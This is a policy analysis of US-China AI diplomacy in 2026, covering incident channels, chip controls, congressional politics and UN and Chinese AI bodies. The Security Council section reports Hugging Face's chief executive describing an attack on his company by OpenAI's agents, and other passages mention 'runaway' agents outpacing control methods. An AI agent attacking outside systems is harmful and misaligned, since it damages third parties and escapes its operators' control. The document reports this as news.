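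But an officer cannot apply a rule that does not define which actions are major or what counts as being involved. Liao warned that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then still approve each action but contribute very little to the decision.

The lack of a text also weakens any political penalty for breaking the understanding. Critics could quote Bessent against the president if American forces ignored it, but they would have nothing from Xi to quote if Chinese forces did. The Shenzhen understanding is much broader than the Lima sentence, which both governments published, but it is less binding and does not clearly count as an agreement until Beijing confirms it.

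### Chip rules and the Nvidia affair

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres outside China. Channel NewsAsia's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* describes a loophole in export controls, which had kept such chips from being shipped to China but left companies free to rent computing power abroad. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

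The rule came in the middle of a scandal. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned in November after the New York Times reported that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The US government was also investigating whether she had smuggled chips. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless". Nvidia said that its board had no reason to believe that Huang had compromised company secrets or national security. He had attended the summits in Beijing and Washington, so the affair touched the diplomacy directly.

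It also set members of the administration against each other. Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed International, a company tied to the businesswoman. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule that the Commerce Department issued. So Bessent's department was tightening controls on China the same week he travelled there to advance the AI dialogue.

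This combination protects Bessent at home, because critics can hardly accuse him of trading chips for safety promises while his own department is restricting them. This is a version of the hawk's advantage. Like the American delegation in Geneva, he offered Beijing nothing on chips, and he said he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports. But he has enough influence over the controls to make it worthwhile for Beijing to ask.

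Beijing opposed the rule but kept talking to Washington. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported objections from both the foreign and commerce ministries. On the day of the summit, the commerce ministry repeated its opposition to recent American measures and, in the same statement, asked Washington to keep talking through the new trade council, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. The council had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. China's account of the leaders' meeting did not mention chip controls or Nvidia, and both Trump and Bessent said the Huang affair had not come up.

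### The exchange due in November

The Shenzhen meeting was apparently not the exchange promised in the September texts. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported afterwards that the two governments had confirmed their next AI dialogue for 27 November. Officials were meeting in person and online, within the trade consultations, to settle its agenda and participants.

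This is a single report of a plan and does not establish that the meeting took place. If the report is right, preparations continued through the dispute over chips, which is modest evidence that the dialogue is durable. But it is unconfirmed whether the two governments met their own deadline, so the dialogue has not yet clearly passed even the easiest test, which is to keep meeting. It had held one official exchange by the Shenzhen summit, the same number as Biden's dialogue.

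### Shelter and leverage

The trade consultations give the AI dialogue much of what its predecessor lacked: regular meetings, officials who prepare them, and two delegation heads who need to see each other anyway. A government that wanted to leave the AI talks would also have to consider a planned tariff cut covering $30 billion of goods in each direction. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times that trade was the "anchor" of the relationship.

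The November meeting went ahead despite the chip rule, the Nvidia affair and heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections, which is some evidence that the anchor holds. Even Rogers Pay of the consultancy Trivium China called it a "significant step" in those circumstances, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*. But it was not a severe test, because both Trump and China, the host, wanted a successful summit, and the incident channel had no operations that either side could have suspended.

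The same article suggests how linking the dialogue to trade could hurt it. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said that Beijing had learned not to keep its side of a promise all at once and would act "step by step". By November China had made only a fraction of its promised farm purchases other than soybeans, and its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war. Holding back gives Beijing something to offer if Washington becomes tougher.

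Beijing could treat AI the same way, attending every meeting but putting off the choice of a contact point until it gets something on chips. With no meetings cancelled, the delay would be hard to distinguish from ordinary slowness. Washington could likewise hold back information about testing until it gets something in return. Some analysts already think Beijing is gaining more from the exchange. Dan Wang of Eurasia Group said that China had gained an easing of the technology embargo while the United States had gained "nothing" strategically. Bessent answered that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them.

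Linking the AI dialogue to trade talks therefore seems more likely to keep the meetings going than to produce a working channel. Economic officials can schedule meetings and keep them from being cancelled, but they do not know how to contain a runaway agent. One remedy would be to set up a technical working group on AI, as the trade council is doing for agriculture. The group could still belong to the trade consultations, but with its own members and meeting dates it would have a better chance of continuing if the tariff talks stalled.

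The tariff truce that Trump and Xi extended in September expires on 10 January 2027. They planned to meet for the fourth time at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, and analysts expected any further extension to wait until then. The Trump administration was also considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models. If the truce lapses, the incident channel will depend on Bessent and He while they are also managing a new trade war.

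## Congress and the Washington policy community

Congress can pass laws that make some venues harder to use than others, and it has done so for cooperation with China since 2011. Lawmakers, officials and think-tank experts also follow meetings with Chinese officials that most voters never hear about, and their disapproval can threaten an agency's budget or an adviser's career.

### A law that depends on who else is in the room

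In April 2011 Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican and a critic of China's human rights record, inserted a clause into a spending law. The Wolf Amendment forbids NASA and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to spend money on bilateral programmes, contracts or coordination with China or any Chinese-owned company. It also stops NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors. Congress has renewed the clause every year since.

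At first, the ban allowed an exception only if Congress passed a law authorising a particular activity. Later wording, quoted in Secure World Foundation's *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment*, also lets an agency proceed if it consults the FBI and certifies, among other things, that the activity poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology or data. An agency would have trouble ruling out any such risk for an AI incident notice that included a model's logs.

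The ban covers only bilateral work, so a participant from a third country can make an otherwise forbidden activity legal. Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* explains the distinction to staff at the university and at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA. A Caltech researcher may write a paper with a Chinese colleague as long as one co-author works in a third country. Researchers may invite a speaker from a Chinese state laboratory to an international conference, but may not then hold a separate meeting with only the Chinese visitors. Adding more American institutions does not make a bilateral activity legal. Caltech advises employees who write to Chinese agencies on behalf of an international group to use the group's letterhead.

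Wolf's law, which restricts NASA's bilateral cooperation with China, encourages people to call an activity multilateral when most of the work is between Americans and Chinese. In 2013 NASA and the Chinese Academy of Sciences agreed to monitor Himalayan glaciers as part of a multinational effort. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation* argued that the work still broke the law because it resumed cooperation under a bilateral agreement. In May 2026 the House committee on China published a report on NASA that also questioned projects that were multilateral in name but bilateral in substance, according to Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and Senator Chuck Grassley had already written to NASA and the FBI about compliance in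 February, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*.

In May 2011, weeks after the Wolf Amendment passed, the White House science office spent about $3,500 on discussions and a dinner with Chinese officials in Washington, SpaceNews reported. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's spending watchdog, concluded in *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011) that the science office had broken both the amendment and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money without Congress's permission.

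The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) had reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that the president alone decides when to negotiate with foreign governments, on what subjects and through which officials, and that Congress cannot take this power away by attaching conditions to funding. It argued that the president also chooses the place, quoting an earlier opinion that "the venue at which diplomatic relations occur is itself often diplomatically significant".

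The president's science adviser, John Holdren, told a House hearing that he had followed this advice. But Wolf chaired the subcommittee that funded Holdren's office, and Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* reported that the office could lose much of its money. An agency therefore has reason to avoid such meetings even if it trusts its lawyers.

The law makes it harder for the White House science office to run a bilateral meeting on AI than for the Treasury, which the law does not mention. Having the Treasury in charge may therefore be a small advantage, although there is no sign that Trump chose it for this reason. A summit of many countries would avoid the problem entirely.

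Congress has also tried to restrict US participation in multilateral venues. In 2009 the Justice Department objected to a law that barred State Department officials from joining delegations to UN bodies chaired by countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism. A similar law could target bodies chaired by China.

Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* describes officials arguing over whether to repeal the amendment almost 15 years after it passed. The House of Representatives' *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* (2025) would instead turn the yearly ban into permanent law. A Florida Republican introduced the bill in July 2025, and it went to the House science committee.

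### A science agreement that leaves out AI

The United States and China have had an agreement on science and technology since 1979. The agreement created a joint commission, which by 2011 oversaw work on subjects including farming, health and nuclear safety, and named the White House science office as the American coordinator. Wolf's ban on bilateral work by that office therefore prohibited it from doing a job the agreement required.

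The original agreement was for five years, and the governments repeatedly extended it. In December 2024 they renewed it for another five years but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI. Negotiators who want joint work on AI safety therefore cannot simply add it to the old commission's agenda. The exclusion also made the renewal easier to defend in Washington, where critics had complained that research cooperation helped China's military.

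Some lawmakers want to restrict private cooperation too. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to stop American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Such a law would still let the two governments send each other warnings, but it could make it illegal for an American laboratory to work with a Chinese laboratory on testing a model's safety.

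### What a president can sign

A president can put an AI understanding in writing as a treaty, an executive agreement or a political statement. These forms differ in how firmly they bind the United States and in what Congress can do about them.

Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and the Senate can attach conditions to its approval. Opponents therefore have more power over a treaty than over any other kind of agreement, but a president who wins approval can show Beijing that both parties support the commitment.

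An executive agreement, such as the 1979 science agreement, can also be binding under international law, but the president can conclude it without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the president to send Congress the text. Congress can then refuse to pay for the agreement or pass a conflicting law, which the president can veto. A later president can usually withdraw from the agreement.

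The 2024 sentence on human control of nuclear weapons was a political statement that created no legal duty, and the two texts of September 2026 appear to be the same kind of statement. Congress cannot reject such statements by vote, but it can question officials in hearings and withhold the money needed to carry them out. Since 2023 the executive has also had to send Congress the texts of important non-binding documents. This requirement does little to expose unwritten understandings, such as the one Bessent described after Shenzhen.

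None of these forms lets a president avoid Congress entirely, because the incident channel would probably still need a law requiring companies to report breaches.

### What lawmakers attacked in September

Supporters of AI diplomacy made the most organised comments on it before Xi's visit to Washington. On 18 September, 29 House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and to Bessent. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, the signatories wanted shared safety standards and red lines, a permanent crisis channel, action to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to others, and contact between American and Chinese researchers. The two governments announced an incident channel a week later, but Bessent's negotiators were already working on it, so the letter may have had no influence.

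Seventeen senators, including Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, went further and asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on how companies develop and test advanced AI. The agreement would include technical means of checking compliance, according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The two governments have not agreed to anything that ambitious.

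Republican hawks focused on other subjects. In a letter also dated 18 September, Moolenaar urged Trump to threaten severe consequences over reports that Chinese entities had helped Iran target American troops. He also wanted Trump to reject Chinese objections to arms sales to Taiwan and do more to keep American AI technology out of China, according to The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026).

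Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, objected to the visit. In a speech reported by Boston 25 News, he said he would have advised Trump not to invite Xi for "such a lavish welcome". He suggested that the president raise Taiwan and China's harassment of Filipino fishermen at the state dinner. But he hoped that the talks on trade and AI would make progress.

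Other senators added complaints of their own:

- Mitch McConnell and three other Republicans pressed for aid and arms sales to Taiwan. After the May summit the administration had paused a $14 billion package.
- Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, wanted Trump to confront Xi over China's support for Iran.
- Chuck Schumer and three other Democrats warned against loosening controls on chips.
- Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, accused Trump of "giving away the store" in return for weak Chinese promises on farm goods and minerals, according to IANS, an Indian news agency.
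- Ten senators from both parties, including Wicker and Ted Cruz, asked Trump to press Xi to release religious prisoners.

These reports suggest that talks about AI risk drew less criticism than trade, Taiwan or the state dinner. They mention no lawmaker who attacked the idea of discussing AI accidents with China, and even Wicker wished the AI talks well. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, evidently saw no conflict between praising the summit and warning, in the same remarks, that America must keep leading in AI.

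But most of these lawmakers commented before the governments published the terms of the incident channel. The channel also had no office and required nothing of companies, so critics had little to attack. Criticism could grow once American officials start sending technical information to Beijing, since Moolenaar's demand to keep AI technology out of Chinese hands could easily apply to a detailed incident report.

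The size of the summit may also have protected the AI talks. Hawks could criticise a war in Iran and a state dinner, so they had little reason to spend time on a warning system. A separate meeting on AI would avoid the objections to pageantry, but critics would have only the AI talks to attack. A large summit also carries a risk. Wyden attacked the whole bargain as a giveaway, and voters who agree with him may not make an exception for AI.

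### Pressure to sound tough

Many Washington experts on China are less hawkish in private than their public language suggests. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed 495 foreign policy professionals between August and October 2023, mostly at think tanks and similar organisations, and later interviewed 55 people. They found broad dislike of the Chinese government but much disagreement about policy. After adjusting for party, they found that 34 percent agreed that America must act fast to contain China and 43 percent disagreed. About 78 percent wanted the two governments to cooperate on shared concerns.

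About 22 percent said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy, while 71 percent said they had not. Of the 75 people who gave examples, 60 described pressure to be more hawkish. Thirty-four percent of people with the least confrontational views reported pressure, compared with 16 percent of those with the most confrontational views.

To test whether pressure changes what people say, Cerny and Truex told half of their respondents that the survey was anonymous and asked the other half to enter their names. If experts feared looking soft on China, the named group should have given more hawkish answers. The named group was not clearly more hawkish overall. But among people who reported pressure, those who gave their names were more hawkish on several questions, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

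This last result is suggestive at best. It comes from a small part of the sample, and Cerny and Truex call the analysis exploratory. The question about pressure came at the end of the survey, so entering a name could have influenced who reported pressure. Some people, especially those with friendlier views of China, left the survey when asked for their names. Cerny and Truex argue that this made the effect look smaller than it was.

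The sample also has limits. Only 6.3 percent of the 7,841 people on the mailing list completed the survey, and 73 percent of respondents leaned Democratic, while 11 percent leaned Republican. People who had felt pressure may have been especially keen or especially afraid to take part.

Interviewees said that people noticed who was getting ahead and adjusted their language on China, particularly if they hoped to work in government, and that direct censorship was unusual. Some avoided the word "dove" because in Washington it implies naivety. One described "hawk inflation," in which people compete to prove that they are tough enough to take part in the debate. Others rejected the idea of groupthink and pointed to real disputes, such as those over Taiwan.

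Cerny and Truex call the most common response "discourse mirroring", presenting a proposal in the language of threat to make it more persuasive. The Wire China's *America's foreign policy hands talk tough on China* (2025) sums up the advice as avoiding the word "cooperation" and never mentioning "engagement", especially around members of Congress. The House Democrats' letter uses similar language, saying that the two countries disagree about much and calling for a "focused and practical" dialogue to reduce the risk of miscalculation.

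This style can make talks politically easier to defend, because a proposal for crisis communications sounds tougher than one for cooperation. But if supporters of engagement hide their views, a president may underestimate how many experts would defend an agreement. Chinese officials who read their public statements may also conclude that nobody in Washington wants better relations.

Pressure probably affects bilateral and unofficial meetings more than large multilateral ones. An expert who joins a small dialogue with Chinese scientists has a visible tie to China, and many of the people Cerny and Truex studied feared that such ties would make them look compromised. Attending a UN conference stands out less. But Cerny and Truex did not ask about venues in their survey, and they finished their fieldwork before Trump began courting Xi. His example may since have made it safer for Republicans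 to support talks.

### What the companies want

AI developers and chipmakers have different stakes in the talks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants both cooperation with China and chip controls, a position close to Schumer's view that America can keep its lead by restricting technology while adding guardrails. The House Democrats cited recent warnings from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI as a reason to talk to Beijing, so the laboratories' public statements can make it politically safer for lawmakers to support talks.

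Chipmakers have more to gain if the governments discuss exports. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, called the export controls a failure in 2025. In November 2026 Trump suggested on Fox News that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Making that offer alongside an AI safety agreement would expose the administration to the accusation that it was trading chips for safety promises.

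Many American companies also use Chinese AI because it is cheap. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The disclosure rule the administration was considering did not include new restrictions, partly because those might anger industry or Beijing. Companies that use these models have a commercial reason to want calm relations with China, whatever they think about AI risk.

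### After Shenzhen and the midterms

The first reactions to the November summit criticised Trump for achieving too little on AI safety. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the meeting had produced no meaningful agreement on AI or nuclear weapons, according to NPR's *Top House Democrat questions what Trump accomplished in Xi-Putin summit* (2026). Meeks had led the September letter, so he was judging Trump by a standard he had set beforehand. In the same interview, he said he would have confronted Xi over espionage, which shows that an opponent can demand both more cooperation and a tougher line.

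Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, responded within hours of Trump's return. They urged him to strengthen American competition by giving American developers of freely downloadable models access to government computing power and having federal agencies use their products. They warned that China was making foreign companies dependent on its technology. As with the September criticism, they targeted Chinese technology, and the report of their appeal mentions no objection to the safety talks.

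Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver on his promises. The new majority is likely to be friendlier to talks on AI risk, however, since Meeks and Cantwell both want them and are in line to lead their committees in January 2027. But it is unlikely to welcome concessions on chips, which Schumer has already opposed. If Beijing insists on linking the talks to chip concessions, the Democratic victory could make an agreement harder to reach.

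Democrats could use their majority to pass the company reporting law that an incident channel needs, but they would still face Trump's veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber to override. A treaty would also need Republican votes in the Senate. Democratic committee chairs could more easily hold hearings on what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. That might force the administration to define the understanding, but it would also give hawks a public occasion to attack it.

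Democrats also have to decide how much credit to give a president they oppose. Praising the channel would help protect it from Republican critics, but it would also let Trump claim a success. They can avoid giving him that credit by arguing, as Meeks did, that he has not gone far enough. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing still sees Trump as a check on more hawkish voices in Washington. If so, Chinese officials may prefer to settle what they can with him and wait to see what Congress does with the rest.

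## The United Nations and China's AI organisation

The United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, and China co-sponsored it. Less than two years later, American diplomats forced a vote on a UN panel of AI scientists and lost by 117 to 2. Three months after that vote, Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to restart official AI talks, so worsening relations with Beijing do not explain the change.

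### Two resolutions without a vote

More than 120 countries co-sponsored the American text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*. It urged governments to protect human rights when they use AI, to encourage testing before companies release their systems, and to help poorer countries benefit. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese text on capacity-building, or helping countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions they need to use AI. The Chinese text had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States, and also called for a business environment that does not discriminate between countries, which Beijing could cite against American export controls.

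Each government could support the other's text while conceding little. China's resolution did not regulate American companies or require the United States to lift any export control. The American text's passages on human rights created no legal duty for China, and those on development matched what China already told poorer countries. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that UN documents on AI habitually pair opportunities with risks. This also made support easier, because a government can quote whichever it prefers.

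The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. The president of the Assembly asks whether anyone objects, and the text passes if nobody does. This procedure records no individual votes for critics at home to complain about. A government that dislikes a paragraph can say so in a speech without blocking the rest. Co-sponsoring is more visible because a government puts its name on the text, but over a hundred other governments did the same.

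Neither Washington nor Beijing had to change a law or a military plan to support the other's resolution, so each could learn very little from the other's promise. Natorski calls such commitments "soft law" and points out that governments still decide what goes into them and whether to carry them out.

Both resolutions left out military AI. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* records that the Assembly dealt with it in a separate resolution in December 2024. Separating the subjects made it easier to agree on civilian AI. But it also meant that neither the US-led nor the Chinese-led resolution covered nuclear weapons, the subject of the only specific AI commitment the two countries made to each other that year.

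The Biden administration kept working on AI through the UN until it left office. In September 2024 the United States and other member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI that year, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

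### Forty scientists and a yearly meeting

The Assembly created both bodies with a single resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess existing research on what AI can do, what harm it may cause and how it affects society, and publish a report every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners to discuss policy. Neither body can make rules, and the resolution limited both to non-military AI.

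Trump had been president for seven months by then, yet the resolution passed by consensus. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, records no American statement about it. That same day, American diplomats demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and were the only ones to vote against it. They could have done the same with the AI resolution. Perhaps the administration had not yet decided that the two bodies mattered, or perhaps it thought a quiet adoption would attract less attention than a lost vote.

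Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates jointly with Beijing. Its delegate said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but still wanted strong capacity-building, and he listed sovereignty among its principles. The United States soon cited sovereignty too, when it rejected the whole arrangement.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel through an open call, according to the UN release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026). After an independent review, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them to the Assembly, which had to approve the list. Members serve for three years and represent only themselves, so an American and a Chinese scientist can agree on a sentence about the loss of human control without committing either government to it.

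### Washington turns against the UN

The American objection became public four weeks after the August resolution. On 24 September 2025, South Korea hosted a Security Council debate on AI. Guterres called there for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, replied that the United States totally rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue the next day.

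Kratsios's speech won approval from some of the domestic audience that mattered to the administration. *Kratsios On AI*, a commentary from the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, praised him for telling the UN that it would not dictate American policy. In October an American delegate told a UN meeting on military AI that controlling AI through the UN or other global bodies was "counterproductive", according to the text the United States published (2025). In February 2026 Kratsios repeated in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", Common Dreams reported.

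The same month, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of Panel members, though the Assembly normally approves such appointments without a vote. The US delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it supported the Panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia.

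America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes along with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). But 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Some may have been absent, and others may have preferred not to choose between Washington and the Panel. The vote made little practical difference, since the Panel took office on schedule, but it put the administration's opposition on the public record, which adoption without a vote would not have done.

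The rejection of the AI Panel was part of Trump's wider policy of leaving international bodies. He began withdrawing from the World Health Organization on his first day in office and announced in July 2025 that the United States would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, whose members had agreed on principles for AI ethics in 2021. A presidential memorandum in January 2026 ordered withdrawal from 66 more organisations, 31 of them linked to the UN. The United States remained in the UN itself, and at the same meeting that approved the Panel, the Assembly appointed an American to the UN's internal inspection unit without a vote.

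### The first Dialogue in Geneva

About 1,500 delegates attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to China's National Business Daily (2026). Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN members alongside companies, researchers and civil society. They also published a summary of a specialist discussion held two weeks later, in which several participants called the result a glass half full and others found the debate too abstract.

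The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, to the meeting, where she spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. A working-level delegation lets a government follow the discussion and state its objections without giving the event the prestige of a minister's attendance, but such a delegation can't make commitments on frontier AI risk.

China's priority had been clear since February, when its delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Many governments agree. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable, because most have no company that could build a dangerous frontier model, but many have hospitals and schools that cannot afford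 AI. Their priority makes it difficult to keep attention on frontier risk at the UN.

The Panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva after only three months of work. It found that AI agents' ability to carry out software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. It also estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. All other countries together have roughly a tenth, so a UN agreement that left out the two rivals would cover very little frontier AI.

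The Panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they feared this would politicise the evidence. That choice weakens the American claim that the UN is trying to regulate AI through the Panel. But a scientific report can influence later rules, so a government that opposes such rules has some reason to object early.

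Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) told readers that the Dialogue had "called for" a global system of AI governance. The calls it goes on to describe came from Guterres, other UN officials and unnamed participants. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, was less optimistic at another event in Geneva that week. She said that getting 193 states to agree was "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

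Some practical contact took place alongside the political meeting. The UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission on access to AI, whose members include executives from the American companies Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. The commission is mainly concerned with the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. At the agency's own conference, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to share methods for evaluating AI models. Such work attracts little criticism in Washington because it involves no claim to authority over anyone, but it also falls well short of a commitment to report accidents.

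### AI executives at the Security Council

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can each veto them. So it could not impose AI rules on either country without that country's consent.

France convened a Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House. The speakers included Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Altman wanted fast incident reports, international standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered vulnerabilities.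 Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to test frontier models and verify compliance.

Delangue described the July attack by OpenAI's agents on his American company, Hugging Face. He said it had defended itself partly with a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted in what they would do, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. His account supports the case for cooperation, but it could equally support the argument in Washington that restrictions on American models help China.

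The executives' requests did not change the American position. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or to create "new global governance structures", and that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported. Since the United States has a veto, he was objecting more to where such discussions might lead than to anything the Council could do to the country. He did accept a smaller role for the UN, in which countries share good practices and build their own expertise.

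China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony" and forming cliques against their rivals. He called for better emergency response and cooperation across borders, and said AI must not become a "rich people's game". Most of his speech invited no specific commitment from China, which made it easier for developing countries to applaud than for American officials to answer. Britain and France both wanted stronger rules. According to Xinhua, Russia's representative wanted humans to stay in control of AI but said each state should decide on its own controls. Russia's position on national controls was closer to the American position than to the French one.

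Two days later the White House announced the incident channel with China, which covers some of what Bengio and Altman had asked all countries to build. The channel has no definition of an incident, and the UN could still help with that, because each government might find it easier to adopt a definition written by scientists from many countries than one drafted by the other. The Panel could describe the possible definitions without choosing one, which would respect its co-chairs' decision not to recommend policy.

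### The same rival under two presidents

Biden and Trump both dealt with Xi's China and kept export controls on advanced chips, but Biden used the UN freely and Trump attacked it. Working through the UN was politically harder for Trump because he answered to different supporters. Surveys and experiments have found that liberals value international organisations more than conservatives do, so Biden could present a resolution with 120 co-sponsors to his own party as an achievement, while for Trump it would look like a surrender of control.

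Changes at the UN probably do not explain the shift in the US position. The UN was producing general statements in 2024, and by 2026 it had a panel, a yearly meeting and officials who spoke of a global system. But the Global Digital Compact had promised both the panel and the meeting while Biden was president, and his administration accepted it. The Trump administration let the founding resolution pass in August 2025, then voted against the people appointed under it six months later, although the powers of the two bodies had not grown in between.

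This is an inference from official behaviour. Nobody has measured how many votes an American president loses by supporting a UN panel on AI. The number is probably very small, since most voters have never heard of the panel. Political damage is more likely to come from activists, commentators and members of Congress who follow the subject. Trump has also publicly sworn to reject any global scheme, so he could face a political penalty for breaking his word if he ever accepts one.

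China's position changed much less than the US position. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that the two countries had swapped roles by September 2025, with China endorsing multilateral oversight and the United States rejecting it. That is a fair description of the United States, but Chinese diplomats had already warned the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative the same year. On 24 November 2026 Fu again described the UN as the "main channel" for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Supporting the UN carries little political risk at home for Chinese leaders, and it becomes more useful to them abroad each time the United States rejects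 multilateral oversight.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also been building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed an agreement to establish it. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that aims to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair.

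Arab48 (2026) reported that the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister to sign, and Indonesia sent a senior economic minister, according to the press release *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (EIN Presswire, 2026). Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised said WAICO had few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones, and they saw it as more about appearances than clear commitments. They were right about the lack of Western members, but their claim about African members is hard to reconcile with the fact that ten of the 29 founders are African.

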